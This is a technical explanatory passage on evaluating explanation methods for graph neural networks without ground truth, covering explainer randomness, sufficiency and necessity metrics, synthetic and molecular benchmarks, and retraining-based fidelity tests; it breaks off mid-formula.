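# Evaluating graph explanation methods without ground truth: stability across random seeds and explanation size

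## What is an explanation of a graph neural network's prediction, and where does chance enter?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). GNNs are used to predict the properties of molecules, flag suspicious bank transfers and group the members of social networks. Like other neural networks, they output predictions without explanations. An explainer is a method, applied afterwards, that is meant to identify the edges, nodes or features on which a trained model's prediction depended.

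For most real tasks, nobody knows what the correct marking would be. Researchers instead judge an explainer by whether the marked part affects the model's output as claimed, whether the explainer marks the same part when run again, and whether the part is small enough to read. Repeated runs can disagree because many explainers use random numbers, which a program generates from a starting number called the seed. Running the same method with a different seed can therefore change which part it marks.

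### Graphs, messages and predictions

A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. One example is a ring of six carbon atoms with one nitro group attached (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms). Without the hydrogens, the graph has nine nodes and nine edges: six bonds in the ring, one from the ring to the nitrogen, and two from the nitrogen to the oxygens. Each node also has features, in this case just its chemical element. A GNN might have to predict whether the molecule is mutagenic. Chemists know that nitro groups on carbon rings can cause mutations, which is why molecules like this one appear so often in papers on explainers.

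A GNN works in layers, and *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) divides each layer into three steps. The model first computes a message between each pair of linked nodes from their current descriptions, which are lists of numbers. It then combines the messages that arrive at each node. Finally, it computes a new description for the node from the combined message and the old description. After two layers, the nitrogen's description reflects every atom up to two bonds away.

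In graph classification, the model then merges all the node descriptions into one, for instance by averaging them, and converts the result into a probability for each label. Our molecule might get 0.92 for "mutagenic". In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node, such as the sport that a person in a social network will take up. A three-layer model can use only information from within three links of that person, so an explainer needs to search only that neighbourhood.

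### The mask and the cut

Most explainers produce a mask, which is a list of importance scores, one per edge, node or feature. An edge mask for the example molecule has nine scores. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) separates soft masks, which can hold any value between 0 and 1, from discrete masks, which hold only zeros and ones. Soft masks are easier to compute, but an edge at 0.4 strength is a kind of input that may not have appeared in the model's training data, and the fraction itself can introduce noise or new meaning.

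A soft mask gives every bond some score, so a chemist cannot read it as a part of the molecule. The usual last step is to rank the edges, keep the k highest and report them as the explanation subgraph. With k = 3, a plausible report for our molecule is the bond from the ring to nitrogen and the two bonds from nitrogen to oxygen. When k is fixed in advance, it is called the budget. Ying and colleagues used a budget of 10 on real data. On synthetic graphs they used the size of the correct answer, which is possible only when that answer is already known.

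The same budget can still yield explanations of different sizes. Ying and colleagues looked for the highest threshold that left an explanation of at least the budgeted size, kept the connected piece around the explained node (or the largest piece, for a whole graph), and included all tied edges. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) simply took the highest-scoring edges in *GNNX-BENCH*, their benchmark of explainers. With either method, a tiny change in scores can change which edges are kept. If the budget is three edges, and the third and fourth edges score 0.71 and 0.70 in one run and 0.70 and 0.71 in the next, the explanations differ by one edge even though the masks are almost identical.

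### GNNExplainer step by step

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced, is a good example to work through because many later explainers use its objective. It looks for the small subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the model's output when the model receives only that subgraph as input. Trying every subgraph quickly becomes impractical, because nine edges allow 512 subsets and fifty edges allow more than a thousand trillion. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, which scales the edge's contribution to message passing, and adjusts all the weights at once.

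The procedure starts with a random raw score $m_e$ for every edge $e$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the score into a weight $w_e = \sigma(m_e) = 1/(1+e^{-m_e})$, so a score of zero becomes a weight of one half. The trained model, whose own parameters stay fixed, then makes a prediction on the weighted graph. A loss function rates the result, gradient descent shifts every score a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. For edges, the loss in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*, an implementation in a software library for graph learning, amounts to

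$$
\mathcal{L}(m) = -\log P(\hat{y} \mid G_w) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{e} w_e \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_{e} H(w_e),
$$

$$
H(w) = -w\log w - (1-w)\log(1-w).
$$

Here $G_w$ is the weighted graph, $\hat{y}$ the label that the model predicted on the full graph, and $|E|$ the number of edges. (A similar pair of penalties handles node features.)

The first term, the prediction error, is 0.11 if the model still gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 on the weighted molecule, and 0.69 if the probability has dropped to 0.5. This term alone gives no reason to discard an edge that doesn't increase the error. The size penalty, $\alpha$ times the sum of the weights, gives a reason because keeping any edge increases the penalty. The entropy penalty is largest when a weight is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1, so it pushes each weight towards 0 or 1 and makes the later cut less arbitrary.

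The balance between these terms depends on the software. PyTorch Geometric sets $\alpha$ to 0.005 and $\beta$ to 1, while another library, Dive into Graphs, sets both to 0.001 in *Source code for dig.xgraph.method.gnnexplainer*. On our nine edges, with all weights near one half, the entropy penalty is about thirty times as large as the size penalty under PyTorch Geometric's settings. Under Dive into Graphs' settings, the size penalty is six or seven times as large as the entropy penalty. A description of an experiment is therefore incomplete if it names GNNExplainer but not these settings.

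Chance enters with the starting scores. PyTorch Geometric draws them from a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$ for a graph of $N$ nodes, or 0.47 for our molecule. About two thirds of the starting weights then lie between 0.38 and 0.62. The loss is non-convex (it can have many separate valleys), so the starting scores can affect where the descent ends. They would not matter if the loss had a single lowest point and the descent ran long enough to reach it. Kosan and colleagues give non-convexity as the reason why two runs of an explainer with different seeds, on the same GNN, produce dissimilar explanations. Ying and colleagues assume convexity in their derivation. They concede that it does not hold for neural networks, and rely on the observation that the descent often ends in a good local minimum.

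The slope of the loss shows one way the random starting scores can determine the outcome. If an edge has almost no effect on the prediction, only the penalties act on it, and their combined slope is $w_e(1-w_e)(\alpha - \beta m_e/|E|)$. The edge's score falls if it starts below $\alpha|E|/\beta$ and rises if it starts above. With PyTorch Geometric's defaults and nine edges, that threshold is 0.045, and a random start exceeds it 46% of the time. Nearly half of the irrelevant bonds would therefore drift towards "important", and the seed determines which ones. On a graph of 100 nodes and 200 edges, the threshold is 1, about seven standard deviations above the mean start, so the scores of practically all such edges fall. With the defaults of Dive into Graphs, they fall even in the small molecule. These results are calculated, not measured, and in a real run the prediction error acts on all the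 edges together and may outweigh both penalties.

### Random numbers in other explainers

PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, proposed a year later, does not optimise a new mask for every molecule. It trains one small neural network that reads the GNN's descriptions of the two atoms at the ends of a bond and returns a score $\omega_{ij}$ for the bond. During training it samples random versions of the mask,

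$$
\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1),
$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the sampled weights come to 0 or 1. It then adjusts the small network so that the GNN's predictions on the sampled graphs match the original ones.

The seed therefore affects the explanations through the small network's initial parameters and every draw of $\epsilon$. After training, the method ranks edges by $\omega_{ij}$ with no further sampling, so repeated runs on the same molecule give the same explanation. The variation appears when the explainer is retrained, which can change the explanations of all the molecules together. Luo and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, but they reported the mean and spread of an accuracy score against known answers, and two runs can have the same accuracy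 while selecting different edges.

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches directly for a connected subgraph instead of using a mask. It begins with the whole molecule, removes atoms step by step and builds a tree of the resulting pieces. Despite its name, the search technique, Monte Carlo tree search, chooses branches by a fixed formula rather than at random. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest value of this formula, which combines the rewards seen so far with a bonus for branches it has seldom visited.

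The randomness comes from the rewards. SubgraphX scores a piece by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that measures how much adding the piece to a set of other atoms raises the model's output, as a weighted average over all such sets. If the piece is the nitro group, the six remaining carbons form 64 sets, and one could check them all. Thirty remaining atoms form more than a billion, so SubgraphX estimates the average from a random sample. A slightly different estimate at one fork can send the search down another branch, where it evaluates different candidates.

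Plain gradient methods involve no chance. They score each input by the size of a derivative, which measures how fast the predicted probability changes with that input and has one value for a given model and molecule. Decomposition methods pass the prediction score back through the layers to the input. Yuan and colleagues note in their survey that neither kind of method includes a learning procedure. Any random component of the GNN itself, such as dropout, still has to be turned off. Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour around one input, and many of them are random. PGM-Explainer, for example, disturbs the features of randomly chosen nodes and records what happens to the prediction.

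Some explainers therefore produce the same explanation on every run. *Measuring What Matters*, a preprint by Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), defines stability as the agreement between explanations of the same input and the same model. Under this definition, a gradient method gets the top score of 1 by construction, whatever edges it marks.

### The explainer's seed and the model's seed

All of this concerns the explainer's seed, with the GNN and the molecule held fixed. Training the GNN also takes a seed, which sets its initial parameters, and changing that seed tests whether the results hold across different trainings of the GNN. *GRAFT* (2026), a preprint on finding the features that matter to a GNN across a whole dataset, varies the GNN's initialisation and compares the selected features by Jaccard similarity (the share of items that two selections have in common). The similarity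 was 1.00 for one type of GNN on the dataset Squirrel and 0.90 for a second type on the citation dataset Cora, but only 0.11 for a third on CiteSeer.

A low figure of this sort does not necessarily mean the explainer is faulty, because two GNNs trained from different seeds are different models. One may recognise our molecule by its nitro group and the other by the bond that joins the group to the ring, and faithful explanations should then differ. When only the explainer's seed changes, the model stays the same, so it cannot account for differences between the explanations. In this report, seed stability means agreement between explanations of the same model produced with different explainer seeds. Yuan and colleagues, among others, also use "stability" for how little an explanation changes when someone slightly alters the input graph, which we call perturbation robustness.

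### Sufficiency and necessity

Whether an explanation fits the model is a separate matter from whether it recurs, and the basic test is to edit the graph and watch the output. Write $p(G)$ for the probability that the model gives, on the full graph $G$, to the label it predicted there. Let $S$ be the explanation subgraph and $G \setminus S$ what remains after its removal. Then

$$
\text{sufficiency gap} = p(G) - p(S), \qquad \text{necessity} = p(G) - p(G \setminus S),
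$$

where all three probabilities are for that same label. Suppose the model gives "mutagenic" 0.92 on the full molecule, 0.88 on the nitro group alone and 0.35 on the molecule without it. The sufficiency gap is 0.04, so the group almost preserves the prediction by itself. Necessity is 0.57, so the prediction largely depends on the group. A good explanation has a small gap and a high necessity. The gap can even be negative, when the subgraph alone makes the model more confident than the whole graph did.

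Papers report these quantities under names that are easy to misread. In the survey by Yuan and colleagues, "Fidelity+" is the average necessity, and higher is better; "Fidelity−" is the average sufficiency gap, and lower is better. The plus and minus indicate only which part of the graph is kept. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, call the gap "sufficiency" and the drop after removal "comprehensiveness", and average both over 99 thresholds instead of using one budget. They also rescale sufficiency so that higher is better. With two labels, an explanation that preserves the probability exactly then scores 0.67, not 1.

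Kosan and colleagues instead check whether the predicted label changes. Their sufficiency is the share of graphs that keep their predicted label when only the explanation remains, and their necessity is the share whose label changes when the explanation is removed. A sufficiency of 0.05 is therefore very good in the unrescaled version of Longa and colleagues but very poor in the benchmark of Kosan and colleagues. Counting label changes is also coarser. If removing the nitro group had lowered the probability only from 0.92 to 0.55, the molecule would still be classified as "mutagenic", and a necessity of 0.37 would count as zero.

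## Why do most real graph tasks have no known correct explanation?

Sufficiency and necessity test an explanation indirectly. If an evaluator already knew which bonds make the example molecule mutagenic, they could check whether the explainer had marked the same ones. Researchers call a subgraph known in advance to be the correct reason for a label or prediction a ground-truth explanation. Few real datasets include ground-truth explanations. Better chemistry or more careful annotation would remove some of the obstacles to providing them, but one would remain even with perfect knowledge of the subject.

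### What the labels leave out

Most datasets record an outcome without its cause. In a mutagenicity test, a chemist exposes bacteria to a compound and looks for mutations. The result applies to the whole compound and doesn't show whether the nitro group or the ring was responsible. Credit datasets similarly record which borrowers defaulted, but not which of a borrower's features or links contributed to the default.

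Experts often cannot identify the cause afterwards. Dozens of chemical fragments affect whether a drug damages the liver, and two nearly identical molecules can behave very differently, so even experienced medicinal chemists struggle to predict the effect. A chemist who tried to mark the responsible atoms would often be guessing. There may also be more than one cause. For example, an amino group (a nitrogen with two hydrogens) on a carbon ring can make a molecule mutagenic, and so can a nitro group.

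Annotators help with text and photographs but are less useful for graph tasks. A reader can underline the words that make a film review hostile, and this still works for Graph-SST2, a dataset that turns review sentences into graphs with words as nodes. It doesn't work for REDDIT-BINARY, where each graph is an online discussion with users as nodes and replies as edges, labelled by whether it came from a question-and-answer community or a general discussion one. The graphs contain no text, so an annotator would have to mark the edges that make a discussion a question-and-answer thread from the pattern of replies alone. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of explainers, cites the abstractness of graphs as one reason true explanations are harder to collect for them.

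Sometimes several subgraphs explain a prediction equally well, which happens easily in symmetric molecules. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and the model predicts "mutagenic" whenever it detects at least one. Either group alone is enough to preserve the prediction. If the answer key lists only the left-hand group, an explainer that reports the right-hand one scores zero for an equally good answer. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), which presents a method for explaining a whole class at once, warns that comparison with only one of several valid explanations can make an explainer look worse than it is.

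Even complete knowledge of the chemistry would not be enough to identify the correct explanation of a prediction, because the model may use a different cue from the one experts know. Suppose chemists had proved that the nitro group causes the mutations. If the mutagenic molecules in the training set also happened to have more rings than the others, a GNN could have learned to count rings, and the rings would then be the correct explanation of its prediction. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, separate "phenomenon-focused" explanations, which should match what people hold to be true, from "model-focused" ones, which contribute most to the prediction. An explainer is supposed to give the model-focused kind, which nobody can determine by studying molecules. *Zorro* (2021), which introduces an explainer, compares collecting the ground truth for a model's prediction to asking the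 model what it was thinking about, and calls it impossible.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by building the graphs themselves and assigning labels according to a known pattern, or motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) describes two such datasets, both used to test four early explainers, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. BA-Shapes starts from a random base graph of 300 nodes. Its designers attach 80 "houses" at random places, then add random edges as noise. Each house has five nodes and six edges, which form a square with a triangular roof. The GNN must label each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as part of no house, and the ground-truth explanation for a node in a house is that house. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 rings of six nodes to a balanced binary tree, and the GNN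 must distinguish ring nodes from tree nodes.

Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* describes GraphXAI, a toolkit for testing explainers that includes a newer, more flexible generator called ShapeGGen. ShapeGGen joins many subgraphs that each contain a motif the user chooses. A node's label depends on how many motifs lie in its neighbourhood. Each graph comes with separate correct explanations for nodes, edges and features. The user can also vary properties such as whether linked nodes tend to resemble each other.

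The usual score against such a key is the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher importance score than a randomly chosen other edge. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The score can be high even when the top-ranked edges are wrong. For example, suppose a graph has 200 edges, six of them in the house motif, and an explainer ranks six wrong edges first and the house edges immediately after. Each house edge still outranks 188 of the 194 others, which gives a score of 0.97, but a six-edge explanation would contain no part of the house. Himmelhuber and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with GNNExplainer. For shoulder nodes, it scored 0.98 on ROC AUC but only 0.51 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the top-ranked edges belong to the motif.

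If a model relies on a planted motif and a suitable score shows that the explainer missed it, the explainer has failed on a problem far easier than most real ones. Researchers can also use planted data to check the scores they rely on when there is no ground truth. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual* (2022) reports such a check on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a mutagenicity dataset, where a score combining necessity and sufficiency ranked the explainers in much the same order as comparison with the ground truth. This gives some reason to trust the combined score on data without ground truth, although Amara and colleagues, using a different fidelity measure and other datasets, found that rankings by fidelity and by ground truth generally disagreed.

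All of this depends on the model relying on the motif. The designer of a synthetic dataset controls the labels, but training determines how the GNN predicts them.

### Models that solve the task another way

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, favour synthetic data with known answers but object to the datasets then in use. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections. One concerns the bias term, a constant that a neural network adds regardless of its input. If graphs of class 0 contain motif A and graphs of class 1 contain motif B, a GNN can output class 0 by default and switch to class 1 when it detects B. It then never uses motif A, so an accurate explanation of its reasoning could not include A. Another objection is redundant evidence. If part of a motif is enough for the right label, an explanation need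 not include the whole motif.

*DT+GNN* (2022) presents a GNN made of decision trees, whose rules people can read directly instead of inferring them with an explainer. On a dataset where each graph contains either a house or a cycle, the model learned only what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations were correct for houses but not for cycles.

On Tree-Cycles, the model learned a shortcut based on how many links each node has. Nodes inside a balanced binary tree have three links (one to the parent and two to the children), nodes at its edge have one, and most ring nodes have two. The model therefore separated the rings from the tree by detecting nodes with two links and then the nodes adjacent to them, without needing to test whether a ring closes. Information from up to two links away covers only five of a ring's six nodes, so the opposite node plays no part in the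 prediction, although the answer key includes it.

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested more directly how much the house in BA-Shapes helps a GNN classify its nodes. They gave a three-layer GNN only the house, only the target node or the node's whole neighbourhood, and measured the entropy of its output, which is lower when the model is more certain. For bottom nodes, the house gave the lowest entropy, at 0.95, against 1.16 for the neighbourhood and 1.24 for the node alone. For shoulder nodes, the neighbourhood gave slightly lower entropy than the house (0.93 against 0.96). For top nodes, the house gave 1.21 and the node alone 1.25, so the rest of the house hardly reduced the uncertainty. For left shoulder nodes, the square or the triangle alone was usually enough for the model to predict the right label, with about the same entropy as the whole house.

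One proposal is to replace the planted motif by trying several candidate motifs around the target node and taking as ground truth the one that gives the trained GNN the lowest entropy and the right prediction. This would be an improvement because it ties the ground truth to the particular model. But GNNExplainer, one of the methods being compared, also optimises for low entropy, so the comparison would become another test of sufficiency.

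Different models can also solve the same planted task by different rules. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three architectures on four synthetic datasets, and the best model of each architecture classified every graph correctly. In one dataset, BA2grid, the task is to detect whether a random graph has a three-by-three grid attached to it. A much simpler rule is to set a threshold on the average number of links per node, which is at most 1.93 in graphs without a grid and at least 2.20 in graphs with one. Such a threshold also separates the classes in two of the other three datasets.

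Fontanesi and colleagues therefore drew up a second answer key, which marks the nodes with more than three links, since these raise the average. They scored the same explanations against both keys. The results for BA2grid with CAM, a method that reads each node's contribution from the last step of the model, were as follows (1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance):

| Trained model | Match with the planted grid | Match with highly connected nodes |
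|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Graph isomorphism network | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Graph convolution network | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Someone with only the planted key would conclude that CAM works well on the graph convolution network and rather badly on the echo state network. The second key suggests that CAM was right both times and that the echo state network had learned the other rule. This reasoning is partly circular because the evidence for what each model learned comes from the explainers whose reliability is in question. Still, an explainer is unlikely to match a rule perfectly by accident, and the echo state network's CAM scores rose to 1.00 on all three datasets that have the shortcut.

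In these cases, a good explanation scores poorly against the wrong key. A bad explanation can also score well, as Zhao et al. (2023) found with their dataset MixMotif in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*. In MixMotif, the type of base graph correlates with the label, so a GNN can learn to recognise the base graph instead of the motif. A good explanation of such a biased model should expose the bias, but PGExplainer produced much the same explanations as it did for an unbiased model. These still closely matched the motifs, so they would have scored well against the planted key despite hiding the bias.

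Zitnik Lab warns that in some benchmarks a trivial baseline, such as a random node or edge, recovers the ground-truth explanation. Faber and colleagues make a similar complaint about methods that just return a node's nearest neighbours. If the motif is always next to the target node, an explainer can score highly by picking nearby nodes without using the model at all. ShapeGGen's designers intended it to avoid both trivial and redundant explanations, and Faber and colleagues built three synthetic benchmarks for the same purpose. Even if a generator makes the planted explanation unique and hard to guess, a GNN may not learn it, and Zitnik Lab cautions against comparing explanations with the ground truth when the model is weak and may rely on something else.

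### How far the supplied answers hold up

These objections show that an answer key can be wrong about a model, but not that it usually is. Amara and colleagues checked the keys that come with two synthetic datasets, two datasets of molecules (MUTAG and Benzene) and one of graphs made from images of digits. They removed a growing share of edges, starting with those in the key, trained the GNN further on the reduced graphs so that it could adapt, and measured its accuracy on new graphs. They then repeated this starting with the edges outside the key, and again removing edges in random order.

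Accuracy fell when Amara and colleagues removed the ground-truth edges first and stayed level when they removed those edges last. On the synthetic dataset BA-HouseGrid, it dropped sharply once they had removed a tenth of the edges. They conclude that the ground-truth edges contain crucial information for correct predictions, which is good evidence against dismissing the ground-truth explanations altogether.

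Two problems weaken this evidence. First, on every dataset except Benzene, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the ground-truth edges. Amara and colleagues attribute this to correlations between edges and to the few important edges that a random selection will include. On the digit graphs, accuracy changed by only about a hundredth. Second, the extra training adapts the GNN to the reduced graphs, so it is no longer quite the model that made the original predictions. Its accuracy shows whether the remaining edges contain enough information to learn the task, which depends more on the data than on what the original model used.

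Other researchers have responded by collecting better data. In the preprint *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) label 50,000 real molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, using explicit structural rules. Three of the seven tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogens such as chlorine. Two more are to detect indole, a pair of fused rings common in nature, and any of the PAINS, 480 published patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening. The last two concern the number and the size of rings. Because a rule generates each label, the cause of the label is certain.

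B-XAIC also includes molecules for which the correct explanation is empty, a case that most benchmarks omit. When a molecule contains no boron, all its atoms are equally responsible for the answer "no boron", so an explanation should not single any of them out. In the boron task, 98% of the molecules contain no boron. Proszewska and colleagues give an explainer credit on these molecules only if none of its scores stands out from the rest.

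Proszewska and colleagues also tested whether their GNN had learned the rules by replacing the atoms in the answer key with carbon. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on a scale up to 100, fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron and from 99.3 to 8.6 for indole. For PAINS it fell only from 94.0 to 39.6, so the model presumably had other cues. For single atoms such as boron, this is about as convincing as such a test can be. It is less convincing for indole, because eight of the nine ring atoms are already carbon and the swap changes only the nitrogen. The result shows that the model needs the nitrogen, but not that it uses the rest of the double ring, which the key also marks. The researchers say they cannot fully guarantee that the model relies only on the intended structure.

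The explainers still did poorly under these favourable conditions. Saliency, a plain gradient method, ranked the right atoms highly when the pattern was present (0.85, where 0.5 is chance), but it singled out irrelevant atoms in about half the molecules where the correct explanation was empty. SubgraphX almost never did that, but it was worse at locating patterns that were present (0.74). GNNExplainer was mediocre at both. The model probably didn't cause these errors on the simple tasks, since the carbon test suggests it had learned the rule.

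Proszewska and colleagues call their benchmark a unit test, which in programming is a small check that a component must pass before anyone relies on it. That description seems right. A few lines of ordinary code can find boron in a molecule, so nobody needs a GNN to do it, or an explanation of that GNN. People want explanations for tasks whose rules nobody can write down.

### Mutagenicity, the case in between

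Mutagenicity data lie between these extremes. The labels come from experiments, as in most real tasks, but evaluators can compare explanations with the chemists' list of suspect groups, which includes azo, nitro and amino groups. The list is an informed hypothesis about the data, though. Proszewska and colleagues point out that the experimental labels may depend on subtler factors than the known groups, so nobody can assign the ground truth with certainty.

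The name MUTAG is also ambiguous, because researchers have used it for two datasets, one of about 200 molecules and one of 4,337. Researchers commonly treat the nitro group as the correct explanation in MUTAG. *DT+GNN* objects to this, arguing that every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so its presence cannot distinguish mutagenic molecules from harmless ones. This objection can apply only to the smaller dataset, since many molecules in the larger one have no nitro group.

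GraphXAI uses the larger collection but keeps only the 1,768 molecules whose label agrees with the presence or absence of a group on a chosen list. This makes the answer key consistent with the labels, but it excludes the 59% of molecules that the list does not account for. A GNN trained on the remainder could still have learned some other pattern that accompanies the listed groups.

Suppose an explainer marks a chlorine atom in a mutagenic molecule that also has a nitro group. The explainer may be wrong, or the GNN may have based its prediction on the chlorine. We can't determine which from the chemists' list of mutagenic groups, but removing the chlorine and the nitro group in turn and rerunning the model at least tests whether its prediction depends on them.

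## What can fidelity test without a reference, and where does it mislead?

A simple fidelity test is to remove the chlorine and the nitro group in turn and measure how the model's output changes. This requires only the graph and the trained model, so it also works on data with no ground-truth explanations, such as bank transfers or new compounds. The test still works when the model has learned a shortcut. If a GNN has learned to count rings, deleting a ring will change its output, even if chemists would point to the nitro group instead. For these reasons, researchers usually try fidelity first when they have no ground-truth explanation.

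### One score for sufficiency and necessity

In the earlier example, the nitro group had a sufficiency gap of 0.04 and a necessity of 0.57. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, a framework for evaluating explainers of node predictions, combine the two quantities into a characterization score. It is the weighted harmonic mean of necessity (fid₊) and one minus the sufficiency gap (1 − fid₋):

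$$
\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{fid}_-}}
$$

With equal weights, the nitro group scores 0.72. Suppose the molecule has a second nitro group and the explainer marks only one of them. The marked group alone gets a probability of 0.88, against 0.92 for the whole molecule, so the sufficiency gap is again 0.04. But when we delete the marked group, the other one keeps the probability at 0.90, so necessity is only 0.02. The ordinary average of 0.02 and 0.96 is 0.49, but the harmonic mean is 0.04 because it is low whenever either term is low.

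These figures use probabilities for a single molecule, whereas GraphFramEx counts label changes across many predictions. Suppose 40 of 100 predicted labels change when the explanation is removed, and 90 stay the same when only the explanation remains. The score is 0.55 with equal weights, 0.45 with 80% of the weight on necessity, and 0.72 with 80% on sufficiency. A user may have good reasons to weight one more heavily, but the choice of weights can change how explainers rank.

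The score also combines averages, which can hide whether individual explanations are both sufficient and necessary. If half of an explainer's explanations are sufficient and half are necessary, it scores 0.5, whether the two halves are the same explanations or have none in common.

Sufficiency is much easier to achieve than necessity. On ten real datasets, with explanations of ten edges, GraphFramEx found that most explainers gave very good sufficient explanations. Only three methods reached a necessity above 0.6 in any of the four settings tested. Two of them, a gradient method and one that deletes each edge in turn, use the model. The third, called Distance, ranks edges only by their distance from the explained node. It probably does well because deleting the ten nearest edges can cut a node off from the rest of the graph, which would change many predictions regardless of what the model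 had learned.

High sufficiency can be just as uninformative. If a GNN outputs "harmless" by default, almost any fragment is sufficient for that label. The whole graph is always sufficient for its own prediction, and removing it leaves the GNN nothing to base a prediction on. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that fidelity measures give this useless explanation the best possible score. Explainers therefore have to be compared at the same explanation size.

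### Fragments unlike the training data

A more serious objection is that the edited graphs may be out-of-distribution, meaning too unlike the training data for the model's output on them to mean much. A sufficiency test of the nitro group, for example, gives the GNN three bonds on their own, an input it may never have received if it was trained on whole molecules. Low error on ordinary molecules does not show that the output on such a fragment is reliable. If the output changes, the fragment may lack the evidence that the model used, or it may be out-of-distribution.

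A sufficiency test is especially likely to mislead when the explanation is small, because it keeps so little of the original graph. A necessity test is safer for small explanations, since removing three bonds from a large molecule leaves most of it intact. For large explanations, the sufficiency test is safer because the necessity test leaves only an unusual fragment of the graph.

The resulting errors can give a valid explanation a poor sufficiency score. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara and colleagues found that the GNN's internal representations of fragments that explain toxicity were closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones, and the model labelled the fragments non-toxic. The errors can also make a wrong explanation look sufficient. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a molecule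 that is mutagenic because of an amino group, but the GNN still outputs "mutagenic" when it receives only a carbon and a chlorine atom. They treat this output as a mistake on an unfamiliar input, which is plausible, though the example alone doesn't rule out that the GNN also relied on chlorine in the whole molecule.

The user wants to know why the model labelled the whole molecule as it did. The model's output on a fragment is a fact about the model, however odd the fragment, but its output on two isolated atoms may have little to do with why it chose that label.

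Amara and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem. They deleted edges from BA-HouseGrid and MUTAG graphs, starting with those outside the ground-truth explanation. These deletions should have done the least harm, yet the GNN's accuracy fell. When they trained the GNN further on the reduced graphs, its accuracy no longer fell. The information needed for the task was therefore still there, so the earlier drop must have come largely from the graphs' unfamiliar shape.

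The same problem may account for some strange rankings. On a version of fidelity that measures sufficiency, the ground-truth explanations scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset that has them except Benzene. Random importance scores ranked first on BA-2Motifs, and the ground truth with its scores inverted ranked first on the digit graphs. Setting an edge's weight to zero instead of removing the edge from the graph also changed the top three methods on every dataset except Benzene. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of this is due to unfamiliar inputs and how much to the GNN using something other than the ground-truth explanation.

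### Retraining on the reduced graphs

GInX-Eval deals with unfamiliar graphs by making the GNN familiar with them. The procedure is the one that Amara and colleagues used to check the answer keys, except that the evaluator deletes edges in the explainer's order, a tenth at a time, and retrains and tests the GNN after each round. If $t$ is the share of edges deleted, the score is

$$
\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}(t).
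$$

A high score means that the deleted edges contained information that the GNN could not recover from the others. A companion measure, EdgeRank, tests whether the explainer put the most informative edges first:

$$
\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1)-\text{GInX}(t)\big].
$$

A 0.2 drop in accuracy adds 0.2 to EdgeRank if it comes after the first round of deletions, but only 0.04 if it comes after the last.

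Retraining changes the ranking of explainers considerably. On ordinary fidelity, gradient methods and Occlusion (which deletes each edge in turn) had always beaten GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, but after retraining they had the lowest scores on every dataset except Benzene. Deleting edges at random even removed more information than deleting them according to the rankings of Integrated Gradients, Occlusion or PGExplainer.

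Gradient methods may still represent the model accurately. Suppose two bonds always occur together and the original GNN relied on only one of them. An accurate explainer marks that bond, but a GNN retrained without it can learn to use the other, so accuracy doesn't fall. Amara and colleagues note that correlated edges can hide a loss in this way until all of them are removed. The test therefore has the same weakness as their check of the answer keys, because it depends more on the data than on the original model.

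The method also takes a lot of computation, because evaluators must retrain the model for each explainer at each level of deletion. Amara and colleagues recommend it for validating other measures, not for routine use. It gives each explainer one score for a whole dataset, so it cannot help a chemist who doubts the explanation of a particular molecule. It also requires permission to retrain the model, which Zheng and colleagues think evaluators usually lack.

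### Changing only a little at a time

Zheng and colleagues leave the GNN alone and make the edits smaller. Their robust version of necessity deletes a random part $R$ of the explanation instead of all of it. Their robust version of sufficiency keeps the whole explanation together with a random part $T$ of the other edges:

$$
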